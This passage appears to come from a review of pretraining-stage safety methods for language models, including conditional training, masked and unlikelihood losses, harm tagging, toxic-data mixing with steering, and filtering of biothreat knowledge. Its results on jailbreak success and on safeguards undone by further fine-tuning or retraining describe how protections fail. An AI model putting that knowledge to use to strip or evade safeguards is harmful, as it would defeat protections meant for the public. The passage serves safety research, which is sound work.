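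Conditional training from the start worked better on all three tasks than introducing feedback later. Models produced 0.0013 detected items of personal data per character when trained with labels throughout, 0.0018 with feedback only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth. The model trained with labels from the start also leaked only as much after ten rounds of adversarial prompts as a fine-tuned model did after one.

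The models that got feedback early also got two to ten times as much of it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The fine-tuned models were also at a disadvantage because the two markers were new to them. Adding the markers made both safety and capability noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests timing directly by varying when safety data enters pretraining and measuring attack success after later fine-tuning on mathematics.

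### What the small models and the automatic scorer leave uncertain

The same classifier labelled the training text, guided the choice of settings and scored the results. If it missed a kind of insult, that insult was labelled good in the training text and went undetected in the final test. The true gap in toxicity could therefore be smaller than the thirteenfold difference in scores. Human ratings of a sample, or a second classifier trained on other data, would have helped to check this.

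A 124-million-parameter model is also too weak to act as an assistant or give usable instructions for a crime, and nobody had trained these models to answer requests, so the study doesn't measure refusal or over-refusal. Toxicity mostly depends on how a text sounds. Conditional training might work less well for harmful advice written in polite, ordinary language, where a sentence-by-sentence classifier has little to detect. The researchers do mention an encouraging result at larger scale, where Google reported good results on toxicity for PaLM 2 after adding control markers to a fraction of its pretraining data.

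Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that a model trained on labelled text has fully learned to write the undesirable text, and only the marker keeps users from getting it to do so. This matters most for models with public weights, whose developers don't control how other people run them.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

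Wang and colleagues propose a fourth treatment, which keeps the toxic sentence in the text but sets its loss to zero. In the scooter comment, the model would not be trained to write "Only an idiot would ride one". It would still read those words when predicting the sentence about the docks, so it could learn to represent what they mean.

They compared this masked loss with an unlikelihood loss during the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its corpus for toxicity. About 5% of those tokens came from Reddit documents that had failed the filter. They measured understanding by training probes to detect toxic comments from the model's hidden vectors, and generation by having the model continue 2,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text.

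Ordinary training on the Reddit documents improved recognition but made the model write much more toxic text. Both alternatives improved recognition more than ordinary training did, and the model wrote far less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic sentences, not from the switch to Reddit. The advantage remained after instruction fine-tuning.

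The penalty again made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless text. Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit documents was 17.91 with unlikelihood and 17.14 with the masked loss, even though the researchers had limited the penalty to sentences the classifier rated above 0.99. They set that limit because penalizing doubtful sentences slightly damaged the model. As they added more toxic data, the masked loss also kept a better balance between recognizing toxic text and not generating it.

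A second experiment used the same benchmark of invented authors as the earlier NPO tests. This time the aim was to teach OLMo facts about the authors without teaching it to write their names.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

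The untrained model scored so high on names because it copied them from the questions. Most of the improvement came from no longer training the model to write the names, and the penalty removed only a few more. Leaving out that training is a useful baseline for any claim about penalties in pretraining, since part of a penalty's apparent effect may come from not training the model to imitate the harmful text.

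Neither experiment involved harmful requests. Even if a model's hidden vectors separate toxic from harmless comments, its behavior may not reflect the difference. The researchers leave jailbreaks and full pretraining runs to future work.

### A filtered corpus that left a model less safe

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested models on harmful requests. They scored the text in a web corpus for harm from 0 to 5, then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on differently treated versions of the corpus. After the same instruction fine-tuning, which included safety examples, all the models resisted nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

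| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With harm tags added | about 8% |

The strictest filter made the model slightly less safe than using no filter. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. But requiring a score of 0 also removed a lot of useful material, which could have weakened the model in other ways.

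The larger gains came from the text the researchers added. A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages as lessons, interviews or conversations that explain the danger. It turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses the other's harmful request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics. Most of this is imitation of safe answers, done during pretraining and with about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text alone. The researchers didn't train a model with a penalty, so the study can't show whether an unlikelihood penalty on the original pages would have helped.

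Harm tagging resembles conditional training. The researchers inserted a special token at random places in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. When the model generates text, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations that make the tag most likely. Adding tags only during fine-tuning left attack success at about 30%, nearly four times as high as with tagging during pretraining.

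That last comparison supports Korbak and colleagues' view that early labels work better than late ones. It used a model more than ten times the size of theirs and tested it with actual requests. It has the same weakness as their experiment, because tagging during pretraining also means many more tagged examples. The effect on helpfulness is a little unclear, because a test on 300 harmless but suspicious-looking requests found no increase in over-refusal, while the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase.

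### Toxic data that made DPO work better

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the pretraining data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and varied the share of posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, between 0% and 25%. They trained two models on each mixture.

Their reasoning concerns how a model stores rare ideas. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. The researchers measured a concept's entanglement as

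E = the largest |v · w| over all other concepts

where v is the concept's direction, w is another concept's direction, and both have length 1. In a toy model with twelve concepts and only four dimensions, the most entangled pair must score at least 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding more examples of them reduced the difference. If toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing it would then damage them too.

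The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the 1-billion-parameter models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts, which are about demographic groups. Steering shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from the direction of toxicity while the model writes.

| After pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
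| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Pretraining on toxic text made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model. DPO benefited far more than SFT, going from nearly equal on the clean model to ten points ahead with 10% toxic text. A penalty may need the model to have a reasonably distinct representation of the unwanted behaviour, which pretraining on a cleaned corpus may not produce. The SFT and DPO data were general instructions and preferences, not safety examples, so the result provides little evidence about imitating refusals.

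Strong steering also reduced general language ability more in the toxic model than in the clean one. Weak steering is the better evidence because it made the toxic model less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with much less damage to language ability.

The benefit against jailbreaks is doubtful. With strong steering, GCG attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests for the model with toxic pretraining and 46% for the clean one, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers also didn't train the models further to see whether the suppressed toxicity came back, which is a worry for a model that began with more of it.

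### Filtered knowledge that stayed away

The best evidence for filtering comes from work on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main corpus. Another passed some of them to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

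They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP, the benchmark on which penalized models regained their accuracy after a little unrelated training. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

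Further training on harmless encyclopedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, the main method O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison. The filtered models also held up better when deliberately retrained on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. That is more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, though the researchers point out that it isn't large in absolute terms.

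Filtering has one advantage over any penalty applied after pretraining. If a model never learned a fact, there is no knowledge to restore, so someone would have to teach it the subject.

But filtered models still answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers helped here because they disrupt the processing of harmful text wherever it comes from, and combining them with filtering worked better than either method alone. No tested combination withstood retraining and supplied passages used together.

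They also tried replacing the removed knowledge with false information, to see whether a model that had learned something wrong would be harder to correct. This didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the subject. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with its vocabulary to guess better. Teaching a model a replacement works for behaviour such as politeness, but apparently less easily for facts.

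Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, refine the approach by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They targeted medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering weakened that knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size across two orders of magnitude. The largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model to learn medicine equally well.

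### Whether a model should see harmful text at all

These findings seem to conflict. Maini and colleagues found that a model needs some exposure to harmful material, and Li and colleagues found that training on toxic text makes toxicity easier to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues, however, found that it is safest never to train the model on certain text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Detailed facts about a pathogen come from a small set of documents, and a model can't work them out without those documents. Insulting someone or complying with a bad request takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text. As a check, they ran their own attacks on the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that a filtered version didn't consistently resist retraining better than an unfiltered one.

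The distinction fits the results, but nobody has tested it within a single experiment. The studies differ in model size, how much text the filters removed and, above all, what they measured. Maini and colleagues counted answers to harmful requests, while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to factual questions. The filtered biology models had no instruction training, so it is unknown whether they would comply with harmful requests. A direct test would remove insults from one copy of a corpus and hazardous biology from another, then give every model the same safety training. It would measure both knowledge and compliance before and after the kind of further training needed for a fair test of durability.

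The result on medicine weakens one argument for exposing models to harmful text. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models could still be aligned on medicine, even though they had barely seen it. If that holds for dangerous subjects, a model could learn to handle questions about a weapon properly without knowing how to build one. It may not hold, though, because medicine is a large and mostly benign field, and a model can recognize a medical question from everyday language.

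Several other projects from 2026 change the text that surrounds or replaces harmful text instead of relying on its removal. *Beyond Safe Data* argues that a model can still generalize in harmful ways from safe text, and inserts regular reflections about safety into the pretraining corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic documents to influence the model's default behavior. It reports that this complements later safety training, has only a marginal effect on general ability, and doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the corpus.

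*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reintroduces a penalty during continued pretraining by applying online DPO to the model's own continuations of a passage. The preferred continuation gives the model a replacement for the penalized one, which unlikelihood training did not provide. The paper also warns that simple filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs.
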